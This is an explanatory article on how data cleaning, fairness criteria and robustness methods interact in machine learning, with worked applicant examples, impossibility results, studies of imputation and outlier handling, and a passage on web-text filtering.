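# Trade-offs among data quality, fairness and robustness in machine learning training

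## Data quality, fairness and robustness: definitions and a worked example

Machine learning builds a computer program called a model by fitting it to examples, instead of using rules written by a programmer. A bank that wants to predict who will repay a loan, for example, collects thousands of past loans with their outcomes. A training procedure then adjusts the numbers inside the model until its predictions match those outcomes as closely as possible. Much of what the model later gets right or wrong comes from the examples. Developers therefore work on data quality (few errors, few gaps), fairness (how the model treats different groups of people) and robustness (whether it keeps working when data are corrupt, when somebody tampers with an input, or when conditions change).

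These efforts can conflict. A rule that deletes strange-looking records can delete a small group whose records look strange only in comparison with the majority's. A correction that gives a small group more influence on the model also gives more influence to any errors in that group's data. Specialists have not always been well placed to notice these conflicts because they worked in separate research communities. *Data Collection and Quality Challenges in Deep Learning* (Whang, Roh and colleagues, 2021) reports that database researchers traditionally studied cleaning, machine learning and security researchers studied robustness, and a separate community studied fairness.

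### From examples to a model

Developers collect examples, clean or filter them, train a model on what remains, and test it on examples they held back. Whang and colleagues cite estimates that preparing the data takes 45% to 90% of the total effort.

Write each training example as a pair $(x_i, y_i)$. The features $x_i$ might be an applicant's income and work history, or the pixels of a photograph; the label $y_i$ is the right answer. The loss $L(\theta; x_i, y_i)$ is a number that measures how wrong a model with internal settings $\theta$ is on that one example. Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimization (ERM), picks the settings with the lowest average loss over all $n$ examples:

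$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta} \; \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} L(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

Nothing in this formula mentions groups, but the average has consequences for them. Split the examples into groups A and B, with $n_A$ and $n_B$ members and average losses $\bar{L}_A$ and $\bar{L}_B$, and the same quantity becomes

$$\frac{n_A}{n}\,\bar{L}_A(\theta) + \frac{n_B}{n}\,\bar{L}_B(\theta)$$

If group A supplies 900 examples and group B supplies 100, a change that lowers A's average loss by 0.01 reduces the overall average loss even if it raises B's by 0.08. ERM favors such changes because it minimizes the overall average. Researchers therefore often report worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy on any group, alongside overall accuracy.

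### What counts as bad data

Database researchers usually define data quality as "fitness for use", which is sensible but hard to check. *A Catalog of Data Errors* (Bhadauria, Harmouch and colleagues, 2026) instead lists 35 specific things that can be wrong with a table. It separates errors, where a stored value does not match the world, from indicators, which only suggest an error and need human judgement. A few of the 35 types matter most here.

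Missing values can be open (an empty cell) or disguised as real entries. In the catalogue's invented employee database, a clerk enters the tax number 12 345 678 901 for a new hire who has not supplied one, and the software raises no error. Duplicates are repeated records of the same thing, such as the employee who appears as both "Jessica, Jones" and "Jessica J." A person recorded twice counts twice in the average loss that ERM minimizes.

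Outliers are values far from the rest. Bhadauria and colleagues class them as indicators because an outlier may be rare but valid. Their database includes a head of security who earns 205,000, while most other employees earn between 40,000 and 80,000. The salary is correct, so a cleaning rule that deleted it would make the data less accurate.

Poor coverage of a group is harder to see, since no individual record is wrong. The catalogue compares the recorded data's distribution with the expected one and flags bias when they differ by more than a chosen threshold. If a firm fails to log its contract staff's training certificates, its records can mislead even if every certificate on file is accurate. A complete dataset can also be imbalanced. Breast cancer records, for example, contain few men because few men get breast cancer. Whether that imbalance needs correcting depends on what the model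 is for.

Training data can also contain wrong labels, known as label noise. Whang and colleagues report that between 8% and 38% of labels were incorrect in several real datasets. Some wrong labels are honest mistakes, as when annotators mistook cheetahs for jaguars, while others come from data poisoning, the deliberate corruption of training data to change the trained model. The simplest form of data poisoning flips labels from one class to another.

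The collections of web text and images used to train current language and image models are too large for people to inspect record by record. Developers instead use data filtering, which removes whole documents, sentences or images based on a rule or a classifier's score.

### Three kinds of robustness

*Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* (2026) defines robustness as the capacity to keep predicting reliably under specified changes in the input data. The term means little unless one names those changes, and three kinds recur in the literature.

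Robustness to corrupted training data is the degree to which a model's behaviour stays the same despite wrong labels or planted examples in its training set. One common defence, trimmed-loss selection, trains only on the examples with the lowest loss, on the assumption that a high loss indicates a wrong label.

Robustness to adversarial examples concerns a finished model. An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly so that the model gets it wrong, such as a doctored stop sign that a car's vision system classifies as a speed-limit sign. Cresswell (2025), in *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Intersectionality*, writes the attack as ERM turned upside down. The attacker keeps the model fixed and searches, within a small distance $r$ of the original input, for the version with the highest loss:

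$$x_i^{\dagger} = \arg\max_{x \,:\, \mathrm{dist}(x,\,x_i) \le r} L(\theta; x, y_i)$$

Adversarial training feeds such perturbed inputs to the model during training so that it learns to resist them.

Distribution shift can occur without an attacker. *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (2025) gives a standard example, a network trained on clear, sunny images that then has to work in the rain. *Robust Processing and Learning* (2026) distinguishes three sets of data: the training sample, the population it came from, and the population the model meets in use. Distribution shift is the difference between the two populations, and it can make a model fail in use even if the model does very well on new cases from the developers' own population.

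Success at one of these does not carry over to the others. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that adversarial training may harden a classifier against small changes to its inputs without revealing a backdoor (a hidden trigger that an attacker plants through the training data). It also notes that statistical methods for removing outliers from the training set do not guarantee protection against small input changes after training.

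### Three definitions of fairness and 200 applicants

The usual mathematical definitions of fairness compare groups $G$ defined by a protected attribute, such as sex, race or age. Let $Y = 1$ mean that a person is truly positive (qualified, or able to repay) and $\hat{Y} = 1$ mean that the model predicts they are.

Demographic parity, which some authors call statistical parity, requires that every group receive positive predictions at the same rate:

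$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid G=A) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid G=B)$$

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed two alternatives that take the truth into account. Equal opportunity requires the same true-positive rate in every group, meaning the same share of truly positive people whom the model predicts positive:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1, G=A) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1, G=B)$$

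Equalized odds adds the same condition for people with $Y = 0$, so that the false-positive rates match as well.

Suppose a company uses a classifier to screen 100 job applicants from group A, 50 of whom are qualified, and 100 from group B, 20 of whom are qualified. The classifier accepts 80% of the qualified applicants and 10% of the unqualified applicants in each group.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
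| Qualified applicants | 50 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Qualified and accepted | 40 | 16 |
| Unqualified and accepted | 5 | 8 |
| Positive rate (all accepted) | 45% | 24% |
| True-positive rate | 80% | 80% |
| False-positive rate | 10% | 10% |
| Precision (accepted who are qualified) | 89% | 67% |
| Accuracy (all correct decisions) | 85% | 88% |

The classifier satisfies equalized odds exactly, and therefore equal opportunity. It fails demographic parity by 21 percentage points. Group B's positive rate is 53% of group A's, below the 80% threshold of the four-fifths rule, a convention from US employment discrimination law that *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) lists among the common fairness measures. Precision also differs, since one in nine accepted applicants from A is unqualified, compared with one in three from B. By worst-group accuracy, however, A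 is worse off, because the classifier is less accurate for A. A developer could therefore defend or condemn the classifier by choosing which row to report.

Hardt and colleagues had two objections to demographic parity. First, it can rule out a perfect classifier, which equalized odds always permits. In the example, a perfect classifier would accept 50 applicants from A and 20 from B, violating parity. Second, parity allows a firm to pick qualified people from one group and arbitrary people from the other, as long as the percentages match. They noted that this can happen without malice when there is little training data for one group. In that case, the unfairness results from a data-quality problem.

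### Why the definitions collide

The 21-point gap is no accident of the numbers. A group's base rate $p$ is the share of its members who are truly positive, here 0.5 and 0.2. Its positive rate is $p \cdot \mathrm{TPR} + (1-p) \cdot \mathrm{FPR}$, where TPR and FPR are the true-positive and false-positive rates. If both groups share the same TPR and FPR, subtracting one group's positive rate from the other's leaves

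$$(p_A - p_B)(\mathrm{TPR} - \mathrm{FPR}) = 0.3 \times 0.7 = 0.21$$

*Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak, 2026) concludes that statistical parity and equalized odds can both hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the classifier's true positive rate equals its false positive rate, which would make it no better than a lottery. In its invented example, a bank preselects mortgage applications from two groups, experienced workers, 33% of whom repay on time, and young workers, 10% of whom do. The bank can preselect 30% of each group and include 70% of the good payers in each, but it then wrongly preselects 10% of the experienced non-payers and 26% of the young ones.

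Precision collides with error rates in a similar way. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that in any group

$$\mathrm{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{1-\mathrm{precision}}{\mathrm{precision}} \cdot \mathrm{TPR}$$

If two groups have the same precision and true-positive rate but different base rates, their false-positive rates must differ. To raise group B's precision to A's 89% while still accepting 16 of B's 20 qualified applicants, the company could accept only two unqualified applicants from B instead of eight. B's false-positive rate would then fall to 2.5%, while A's would stay at 10%.

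Chouldechova wrote about COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to score a defendant's risk of reoffending. The news organization ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be rated high risk. Northpointe, the developer, answered that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Both claims were correct. In the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so a tool with equal precision for both groups had to have at least one error rate that differed between them.

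Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved the corresponding result for scores that express a probability. They considered three conditions: calibration within each group (of the people with a score of 0.7, 70% turn out positive), equal average scores for the truly positive members of both groups, and equal average scores for the truly negative members. All three can hold at once only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates. In the applicant example, calibrated scores would be 0.89 for the people the classifier accepts from A and 0.18 for those it rejects, compared with 0.67 and 0.05 in B. Qualified applicants would then average 0.75 in A and 0.54 in B, which violates the second condition. The theorem holds for any method of scoring, including human judgment.

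How much this matters in practice depends on the size of the base-rate gap. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that scores can nearly meet all the conditions only if the data nearly allow perfect prediction or have nearly equal base rates. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) reports a study of 18 real datasets in which, with small tolerances, many models were approximately fair by several of the conflicting measures. The two findings are compatible. For example, if group B had 45 qualified applicants instead of 20, the same classifier would have a precision of 87% in B and 89% in A, a difference few people would consider serious.

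### Forced conflicts and wasteful methods

The trade-off frontier between two goals is the set of attainable models that cannot be improved on one goal without getting worse on the other. For models on the frontier, the conflict comes from the problem itself. A model short of the frontier could be improved on one goal without getting worse on the other, so at least part of its apparent trade-off comes from the method that produced it.

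Suppose the company enforces demographic parity by cutting group A's acceptances to group B's 24. This is levelling down, which means closing a gap by making the better-served group worse off. Even with a perfect classifier, at least 26 of A's 50 qualified applicants must now be rejected. If the company fills the 24 places at random from the 45 people its classifier accepted, about 21 of those chosen will be qualified. If it draws at random from all 100 applicants in group A, about 12 will be. Both procedures achieve exact parity, but the second accepts about nine fewer qualified people. Anyone who evaluated only the second procedure would wrongly attribute that loss to fairness.

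Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, worked out such a frontier in general. For yes-or-no decisions, let $\varepsilon$ be the gap in positive rates between the groups and $\rho$ the larger of the gaps in true-positive and false-positive rates. In each group, the model's power to tell positives from negatives obeys

$$|\mathrm{TPR} - \mathrm{FPR}| \le \frac{\varepsilon + \rho}{|p_A - p_B|}$$

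For the applicants, the right-hand side is 0.21 / 0.3 = 0.7 and the left-hand side is also 0.7, so the classifier is exactly at the limit. For groups with these base rates, any rule as informative as this one must have at least 21 points of unfairness in some mix of the two kinds.

Real methods often fall short of the limit. Smola and Smola tested three techniques that rewrite the data to hide group membership before training, using COMPAS and two US income datasets. Most of the resulting models fell well below the limit. Smola and Smola also set separate decision thresholds for each group, with some randomization, and these matched the limit as long as the groups' error rates stayed equal. So a good part of the accuracy loss from the rewriting techniques was not needed to achieve fairness.

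A frontier also depends on what the developer can change. Hardt and colleagues showed that a developer who can only adjust a finished classifier's answers is limited to the true-positive and false-positive rates achievable by mixing those answers with their opposites and with blanket acceptance or rejection. More informative features or cleaner labels can make better rates achievable. The arithmetic relationship between parity and equalized odds stays the same, but better data may reduce the accuracy loss measured on a particular dataset.

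### Why the goals meet in the training data

Many of the interventions above amount to edits of the same sum. Give every example a weight $w_i$, allow its features and label to be replaced by $x_i'$ and $y_i'$, and training becomes

$$\min_{\theta} \; \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i \, L(\theta; x_i', y_i')$$

Deleting a record sets its weight to zero, and correcting a record changes $x_i'$ or $y_i'$. A common fairness method raises the weights of examples from a small group. Trimmed-loss selection sets the weights of high-loss examples to zero. Adversarial training replaces $x_i$ with the nearby input that has the highest loss.

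These goals can conflict. To give the 900 examples from A and the 100 from B equal total influence, a developer would weight each B example nine times as heavily as an A example, which would also give each wrong label in B nine times the influence. An attacker who knew about the weighting would know to target B with poisoned examples. Cleaning and robust training can also harm B. The cleaning rule may treat an unusual but correct record from B as an outlier, the training procedure may treat it as mislabeled, and either may discard it. Whang and colleagues also warn that when data are already biased, removing noise can remove too much from an underrepresented group. They add that fair training tends to assume clean data, although the recorded group membership may itself be wrong or missing, and that robust training tends to aim at overall accuracy, which can hide poor performance on a minority.

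Bad labels can distort even the conflicts that seem unavoidable. The impossibility results take base rates as given, but the accuracy of those rates depends on the labels. Bargh and colleagues accept recorded outcomes for loans, where a person either repaid on time or did not, but caution that labels from past human decisions, such as hiring, may reflect discrimination. If ten of B's supposedly unqualified applicants were in fact qualified, the base-rate gap would be 20 points instead of 30, and a classifier with the same true-positive and false-positive rates would miss parity by 14 points instead of 21.

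Some interactions are helpful. Cresswell's survey focuses on harmful ones, but it also cites work by Sun and colleagues (2022) in which carefully chosen interventions supported fairness and robustness together. Correcting those ten labels would be a simple example, because it would remove errors from the data, bring the measured rates for group B closer to the truth, and leave ten fewer errors for the reweighting to multiply by nine.

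## How cleaning tabular data affects different groups

Tables of personal data, such as loan files and census returns, usually contain blanks, implausible values and wrong labels. Many companies retrain their models on fresh data often, some every night, and leave the cleaning to software. The software flags suspicious records, then deletes them or replaces the suspicious values. Both steps can affect groups differently. A detection rule may flag one group's records more often than another's, and a replacement value computed from the whole table mostly reflects the largest group.

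*Automated Data Cleaning can Hurt Fairness in Machine Learning-Based Decision Making* (Guha, Arif Khan and colleagues, 2024) measured how data cleaning affects different groups in five public datasets. Adult (48,844 people) and Folk (378,817 Californians) come from US census data, and both are used to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. Two others contain credit records, for 150,000 and 1,000 people respectively. The fifth contains heart-disease measurements for 70,000 patients. The study compared groups by sex, race or age, treating men, white people and older people as privileged.

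Guha and colleagues compared 100 models trained on cleaned data with 100 trained on uncleaned data for each combination of dataset, cleaning method and model type. They trained 26,400 models and counted a difference only if it was statistically significant. They measured accuracy, equal opportunity, demographic parity and predictive parity, which requires equal precision in every group. In lending, equal opportunity protects applicants who would repay, while the bank cares about precision because it wants the people it accepts to repay.

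| Share of configurations: worse / no clear change / better | Filling in missing values (108) | Replacing outliers (189) | Flipping suspect labels (21) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 13% / 44% / 44% | 48% / 30% / 22% | 24% / 14% / 62% |
| Equal opportunity | 37% / 48% / 15% | 49% / 48% / 4% | 5% / 14% / 81% |
| Predictive parity | 22% / 47% / 31% | 24% / 61% / 15% | 48% / 19% / 33% |

Cleaning worsened demographic parity more often than it improved it. Filling in missing values worsened it in 36% of configurations and improved it in 24%, and flipping labels worsened it in more than 75%. Cleaning outliers lowered accuracy almost half the time, although the paper's abstract describes cleaning as unlikely to worsen accuracy. The label results come from few configurations because the study tried only one detector and one repair for labels.

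### Deleting incomplete records

Values go missing for many reasons, several of which differ by group. *Fairness and Missing Values* (Martínez-Plumed, Ferri and colleagues, 2019) lists questions that do not apply to everyone, less systematic data collection for minorities, and people withholding facts they expect others to use against them. Guha and colleagues found more missing values in the disadvantaged group in four of the six combinations of dataset and protected attribute they could compare.

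Statisticians classify missing values by what determines whether a value is missing. Let $X$ be the full data, $X_{\mathrm{obs}}$ the part that somebody recorded, and $R$ an indicator of which values are missing. Arif Khan, Herasymuk and colleagues (2025), in *Still More Shades of Null*, illustrate the three standard cases with job applicants' salaries:

- Missing completely at random, $P(R \mid X) = P(R)$: clerical errors lose some salaries, no matter whose they are.
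- Missing at random, $P(R \mid X) = P(R \mid X_{\mathrm{obs}})$: applicants with little experience leave the salary box blank more often, and the table records their experience.
- Missing not at random, $P(R \mid X) \neq P(R \mid X_{\mathrm{obs}})$: applicants with low salaries withhold them in the hope of a better offer, and nothing else in the table explains the blanks.

The simplest way to handle missing values is to delete incomplete rows. If values are missing completely at random, deletion only makes the sample smaller. Otherwise, it can distort the data. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues rejected the assumption that values were missing completely at random for all three datasets they tested.

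Suppose a company has records of 1,000 past applicants. Group A has 800, half of them qualified. Group B has 200, of whom 80 (40%) are qualified, so the groups' base rates differ by 10 points. In group A, 20 qualified and 20 unqualified applicants have incomplete records, and deleting them leaves A's base rate at 50%. In group B, 50 applicants have incomplete records. The effect of deleting those 50 depends on who they are:

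| Incomplete records in B | B's remaining applicants | B's base rate | Gap to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 qualified, 30 unqualified | 60 of 150 qualified | 40% | 10 points |
| 35 qualified, 15 unqualified | 45 of 150 qualified | 30% | 20 points |
| 5 qualified, 45 unqualified | 75 of 150 qualified | 50% | 0 points |

In general, if a share $m_1$ of a group's positives and a share $m_0$ of its negatives have incomplete records, deletion changes the group's base rate from $p$ to

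$$p' = \frac{p(1-m_1)}{p(1-m_1) + (1-p)(1-m_0)}$$

The rate stays the same only if $m_1 = m_0$. A developer who counts incomplete rows per group would find 50 in every version of the example, and could not tell from that whether deletion will double the gap or erase it. Even when deletion erases the gap, the real applicants have not changed, and a model trained on the remaining rows will overrate group B. In all three versions, B also shrinks from 20% of the table to 16.5%, which gives it less weight in ordinary training.

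Real effects tend to be smaller. Valentim, Lourenço and Antunes (2019), in *The Impact of Data Preparation on the Fairness of Software Systems*, give counts for the Adult dataset's training data before and after deleting incomplete rows. Deletion removes 6.5% of the men and 9.2% of the women. In both groups the deleted people are disproportionately low earners, so the share of high earners rises from 30.6% to 31.4% among men and from 10.9% to 11.4% among women. The difference between these shares, a common measure of demographic parity, widens from 19.6 to 20.0 percentage points, which makes the dataset slightly less equal. But the ratio of the women's share to the men's, another common measure, rises from 35.8% to 36.2%, which makes it slightly more equal.

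Martínez-Plumed and colleagues compared complete and incomplete rows in Adult, the COMPAS recidivism data and a list of Titanic passengers, each with two protected attributes. In all six comparisons, the gap in favourable outcomes between groups was smaller among the incomplete rows. In Adult, the gap between men and women was 11 points among incomplete rows and 20 among complete rows. They concluded that incomplete rows are "fairer" and that developers should stop throwing them away.

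Arif Khan and colleagues object to the wording, arguing that fairness is a property of a model's decisions rather than of rows of data. They argue that the result is better read as a warning that dropping rows with missing values can make a model less fair. Even on that reading, the evidence is modest. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues trained decision trees that can handle missing values directly. In four of six cases, trees trained on all rows had smaller parity gaps than trees trained only on complete rows, but each of these four improvements was smaller than the typical variation between repeated runs.

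Developers also delete whole rows, for instance to balance the labels. Random undersampling discards records from the more common class until both classes are the same size. Valentim and colleagues found that this sometimes made predictions less fair than leaving the data alone. This may be because undersampling can widen gaps between groups. By their counts for the Adult dataset, most women are low earners, so discarding low earners at random until the classes match would raise the share of high earners to about 58% among men but only 28% among women, widening the gap from 20 points to 30. Valentim and colleagues also tried deleting the sex column. This was important for getting fairer models but did not remove all unfairness, since other columns correlate with sex, and in some settings it made the predictions less fair.

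### Filling in the blanks

Imputation, the alternative to deletion, replaces missing values with estimates. The simplest methods use the column's mean or median for numbers and its most frequent value for categories. Suppose the 800 applicants in group A earn 50,000 on average and the 200 in group B earn 40,000, so the overall mean is 48,000. Mean imputation would then assign a B applicant with a missing salary 8,000 more than the group's average, and an A applicant 2,000 less. If B's salaries are missing more often, the imputed table will understate the pay gap and make salary less informative about B's applicants.

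Martínez-Plumed and colleagues compared this kind of imputation with deletion for six types of model. Imputation usually gave higher accuracy, and higher accuracy usually came with a larger parity gap. Random forests, which combine many decision trees, were an exception because imputation made them more accurate without widening the gap. In five of the six comparisons, every model on the trade-off frontier between accuracy and parity was trained on imputed data.

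Guha and colleagues also compared imputation with deletion, because their uncleaned baseline dropped incomplete rows from the training data. At test time, the baseline filled in missing values instead, since a lender cannot drop an applicant who leaves a box blank. Their results are less favourable to imputation, which rarely reduced accuracy but worsened equal opportunity more than twice as often as it improved it.

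The results were different for intersectional groups, which are defined by two attributes at once, such as Black women compared with white men. Imputation improved equal opportunity in 28% of configurations and worsened it in 22%, and it improved predictive parity in 52% and worsened it in 6%. Demographic parity still worsened more often than it improved. These comparisons leave out everyone who is privileged on one attribute and disadvantaged on the other, so fairness can improve for Black women relative to white men while worsening for women relative to men.

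Dummy imputation, a simple method that fills every blank in a category column with the same special value, in effect "missing", improved fairness in 35 cases, compared with 18 for other ways of filling category columns. Guha and colleagues attribute this to the model's ability to treat the blank as information. In Folk, for example, the occupation field is empty for people under 18 because the question does not apply to them. A dummy value preserves that information, whereas filling in the most common occupation would wrongly record them as having a job.

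Other studies disagree about imputation in general, and *The influence of missing data mechanisms and simple missing data handling techniques* (2025) reviews several of them. Fernando and colleagues (2021) found that imputation gave higher accuracy but lower fairness than deletion, though they measured fairness only by demographic parity. Caton and colleagues (2022) found on three datasets that the effect of an imputation method depended on which classifier they trained afterwards.

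An improved fairness score can also be a sign of damaged data. Azzalini, Cappiello and colleagues (2023), in *Data Quality and Fairness*, deleted up to 90% of the values in the Adult dataset and filled the gaps with replacements. When they drew replacements from each column's existing distribution, their fairness measures improved as they deleted more values. When they always inserted the column's rarest value, fairness improved until about 60% of the values were gone, then fell quickly. They attribute the improvement to the replacements rebalancing the dataset between men and women. But a table filled with random draws also contains little information about each person, which gives a model less to use in discriminating between people.

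### When blanks follow a different pattern after training

Arif Khan and colleagues ran the largest of these experiments, covering 29,736 combinations of dataset, missing-data scenario, imputation method and model. They started from seven complete datasets and removed values themselves, so they knew the true values. In one scenario with diabetes data, women's family medical history was missing twice as often as men's. They tested deletion and 14 other methods, from medians to neural networks.

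When values were missing in the same pattern in training and testing, most imputation methods produced the same gap in true-positive rates between groups as a model trained on complete data. The gap was near zero for the heart-disease data and about 20 points for a bank's marketing data. The exception was BoostClean, which cleans the data and trains the model jointly. It halved the gap on the bank data and nearly closed a 10-point gap on Folk's income task, but it slightly widened the gap on two other datasets. On Folk, its F1 score (a combined measure of precision and true-positive rate) was also 0.08 lower than that of other methods.

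Arif Khan and colleagues conclude that deleting rows with missing values is the least effective strategy for accuracy, fairness and stability. Their evidence is strong for accuracy, since deletion lowered F1 by up to 0.1 on the small diabetes dataset. It is weaker for fairness, because deletion narrowed the gap between groups on the bank data. They designed some scenarios so that disadvantaged people withheld information that would hurt their chances, and deleting those people's rows removed some of the evidence against their group.

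Fairness became much less predictable when the pattern of missing values changed between training and testing. MissForest, an imputation method based on random forests, had the most robust F1 under such changes, but its effect on the true-positive gap in the diabetes data followed no clear rule. When training values were missing completely at random, MissForest preserved the original gap if 30% of both the training and the test data had blanks, and widened it if the training share was 10% or 50%. When the training blanks depended on recorded attributes such as sex, the reverse happened. Some of this may be noise, since the dataset covers only 952 people and a few changed predictions can move the gap by several points. Still, a developer who tests an imputation method on historical data has little assurance that the result will hold if a redesigned form makes a question optional.

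The developer also cannot check fairness by measuring how well the method fills in each group's missing values. On the diabetes data, four methods that were almost equally good at filling in both groups' values produced models with true-positive gaps ranging from 4 to 12 points. On the German credit data, five methods that differed widely on this measure led to nearly the same small gap.

### Outliers that are normal for a group

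Guha and colleagues used three outlier detectors. One flags values more than three standard deviations from the column's mean. The interquartile rule flags values that lie outside the middle half of the data by more than 1.5 times that half's width. An isolation forest works on whole records and flags the roughly 1% that are easiest to separate from the others.

A value that is rare in the whole table can be common within one group. For example, a table of 1,000 employees might have 900 members of group A and 100 of group B. All of group A and 40 members of group B work between 38 and 42 hours a week, spread evenly over that range, while the other 60 members of B work 20 hours. The middle half of the data runs from 39 to 41 hours, so the interquartile rule flags anything below 36 or above 44. It flags 60% of group B and nobody in group A. The standard-deviation rule does the same, because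 its lower limit is about 24 hours. If the software then replaces the flagged values with the median, the table will record the 60 part-time workers as full-time workers with unusually low pay.

Azzalini and colleagues note that other researchers built an outlier detector called FairLOF because ordinary detectors can mistake under-represented groups for outliers. In Guha and colleagues' datasets, however, the group that detectors flagged more varied with the detector and the dataset.

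Replacing outliers worsened equal opportunity in 92 of 189 configurations and improved it in seven. The replacement value made little difference, but the outlier detector made some. The interquartile rule worsened fairness in 42% of cases, compared with 35% for the isolation forest and 28% for the standard-deviation rule. Guha and colleagues attribute the interquartile rule's worse results to the many valid records it flags. This would also explain the loss of accuracy, since replacing a true value with a median destroys information about that person.

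### Flipping labels that look wrong

Guha and colleagues used cleanlab, a software library that compares recorded labels with a model's predictions and flags those that are probably wrong. They then flipped every flagged label. This is risky for a small group because the model may have learned mainly from the majority. If most qualified applicants in group A have degrees and most in group B have trade certificates, a model that relies on degrees may lead cleanlab to flag a correct "qualified" label in B. Flipping that label would add the model's error to the training data.

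Flagged labels did not follow this pattern, as cleanlab flagged a larger share of the privileged group in most comparisons. This is weak evidence about where the real errors are, because these datasets have no verified labels and the records are anonymous, so researchers cannot check the labels with the people described. Guha and colleagues suspect that the detectors mostly find the kinds of error common in the majority and miss others. They therefore leave open whether disadvantaged groups have worse data, except for missing values, which researchers can count directly.

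Label repair had the best results of the three kinds of cleaning. It improved equal opportunity in 17 of 21 configurations for single attributes and in all 12 for intersectional groups. Predictive parity worsened more often than it improved, and demographic parity usually worsened too, which is unsurprising because flipping labels changes each group's base rate. Guha and colleagues attribute these results to the retrained models becoming less conservative, which meant they missed fewer deserving people in the disadvantaged group but accepted more undeserving people in the privileged one. The researchers did not flip labels in the test data, so any wrong labels there still affect the measured rates.

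### Why accuracy is a poor guide to choosing a method

Developers usually try several cleaning methods and keep the one that gives the most accurate model on held-out data. Overall accuracy, like average loss, depends more on large groups than on small ones, so a cleaning method can raise it while making the model worse for a small group.

Guha and colleagues found that many cleaning configurations that raised accuracy also worsened equal opportunity. Of the 47 imputation configurations that raised accuracy, 21 worsened equal opportunity and 12 improved it. Of the 42 outlier-cleaning configurations that raised accuracy, 28 worsened equal opportunity and none improved it. In contrast, of the 13 label-cleaning configurations that raised accuracy, 10 improved equal opportunity and none worsened it.

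A higher model score does not prove that the data are cleaner. Maurino (2025), in *How Data Quality Affects Machine Learning Models for Credit Risk Assessment*, added errors to a loan dataset and found that some of them raised a model's F1 score by as much as 17%.

Measuring fairness when choosing a cleaning method can avoid most of the conflict between cleaning and fairness. Guha and colleagues grouped their results into 60 cases, each a combination of dataset, protected attribute, error type and fairness measure. At least one cleaning method did not worsen fairness in 53 cases, and at least one improved it in 30. At least one method improved both fairness and accuracy in only 17 cases. The methods that did well, such as dummy values and label repair, tended to preserve information or correct probable errors, whereas outlier replacement often overwrote true values.

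These counts come from naturally occurring errors, but systematic errors may be harder to repair. *Stress-Testing ML Pipelines* injected systematic errors and found that automated cleaning methods were sensitive to even small amounts of them.

*Stress-Testing ML Pipelines with Adversarial Data Corruption* (2025) reports that wrong labels and selection bias (a sample that leaves out some kinds of people) distort the relationship between features and labels, so they hurt models more than the same amount of missing values did.

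Having people make the cleaning decisions does not remove the problem. *The Human Factor in Data Cleaning* (2026) finds signs of well-known cognitive biases in common cleaning tasks, among both senior and junior practitioners. It also warns that people can remove valid but unusual records in ways that are hard to audit. Keeping the original table and a log of every deletion and replacement would at least let someone compare the effects on each group afterwards.

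Cleaning also cannot remove some group differences. Maurino cites research that found US credit scores to be 7% to 9% less predictive for minority and low-income borrowers, mainly because those borrowers have short or sparse credit histories. Every entry in such a file may be correct, so to predict repayment better a lender would need more information, such as a longer record of payments.

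## Whose text and images are removed when web data is filtered

Language and image models learn from copies of the public web, mostly from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. Much of this data is spam, advertising, pornography or repeated text, so developers discard most of it before training. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026), filters modelled on those of RefinedWeb, a public training corpus, kept 13% of the data.

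Web pages, unlike census tables, have no column for sex or race, so researchers can't directly count how many pages a filter removes from each group. They have to infer the group from dialect, names, identity words or faces, and mistakes in that inference weaken several of the findings.

### How filters score text

The simplest filter is a blocklist. Google's Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus (C4) left out every page containing any word from a list of "bad" words, which was originally used to filter a search engine's autocomplete suggestions. The rule applies regardless of context, so it can remove medical advice about sex as well as pornography.

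A toxicity classifier is a model trained on text that people have labelled as abusive or harmless. It gives each sentence or page a probability of being toxic, and developers remove everything above a cut-off such as 0.8. Which text gets removed depends heavily on the classifier. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, ran several classifiers on the same web text, and one, profanity-check, flagged only 36% of the sentences that another flagged.

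Other filters select text that resembles sources developers already trust. For GPT-3, OpenAI trained a classifier to distinguish Wikipedia articles, books and pages popular on Reddit from random web pages, then favoured the web pages that most resembled the trusted text. Quality here means similarity to what encyclopedia editors, publishers and Reddit users write or recommend. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan et al., 2022) found that this filter scored text from larger schools in wealthier, urban areas higher.

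A perplexity filter applies a similar standard word by word. CCNet, a pipeline for cleaning Common Crawl, uses a small language model trained on Wikipedia to predict each word $w_i$ from the four words before it. The perplexity of a page with $N$ words measures how badly the predictions fit:

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(w_i \mid w_{i-4}, \dots, w_{i-1})\right)$$

When developers filter web pages by perplexity, they discard the pages with the highest values. If the model gives every word of a ten-word sentence a probability of 1 in 100, the sentence's perplexity is 100. Some dialects allow "he running" where mainstream English requires "he is running". If the model instead gives "running" a probability of 1 in 10,000 after "he", the sentence's perplexity rises to 158. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered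 Large Language Models* that using Wikipedia as the standard of quality mainly preserves Standard American English in a neutral, semi-formal style. Some newer pipelines instead use a language model to grade pages against a written definition of quality, such as educational value.

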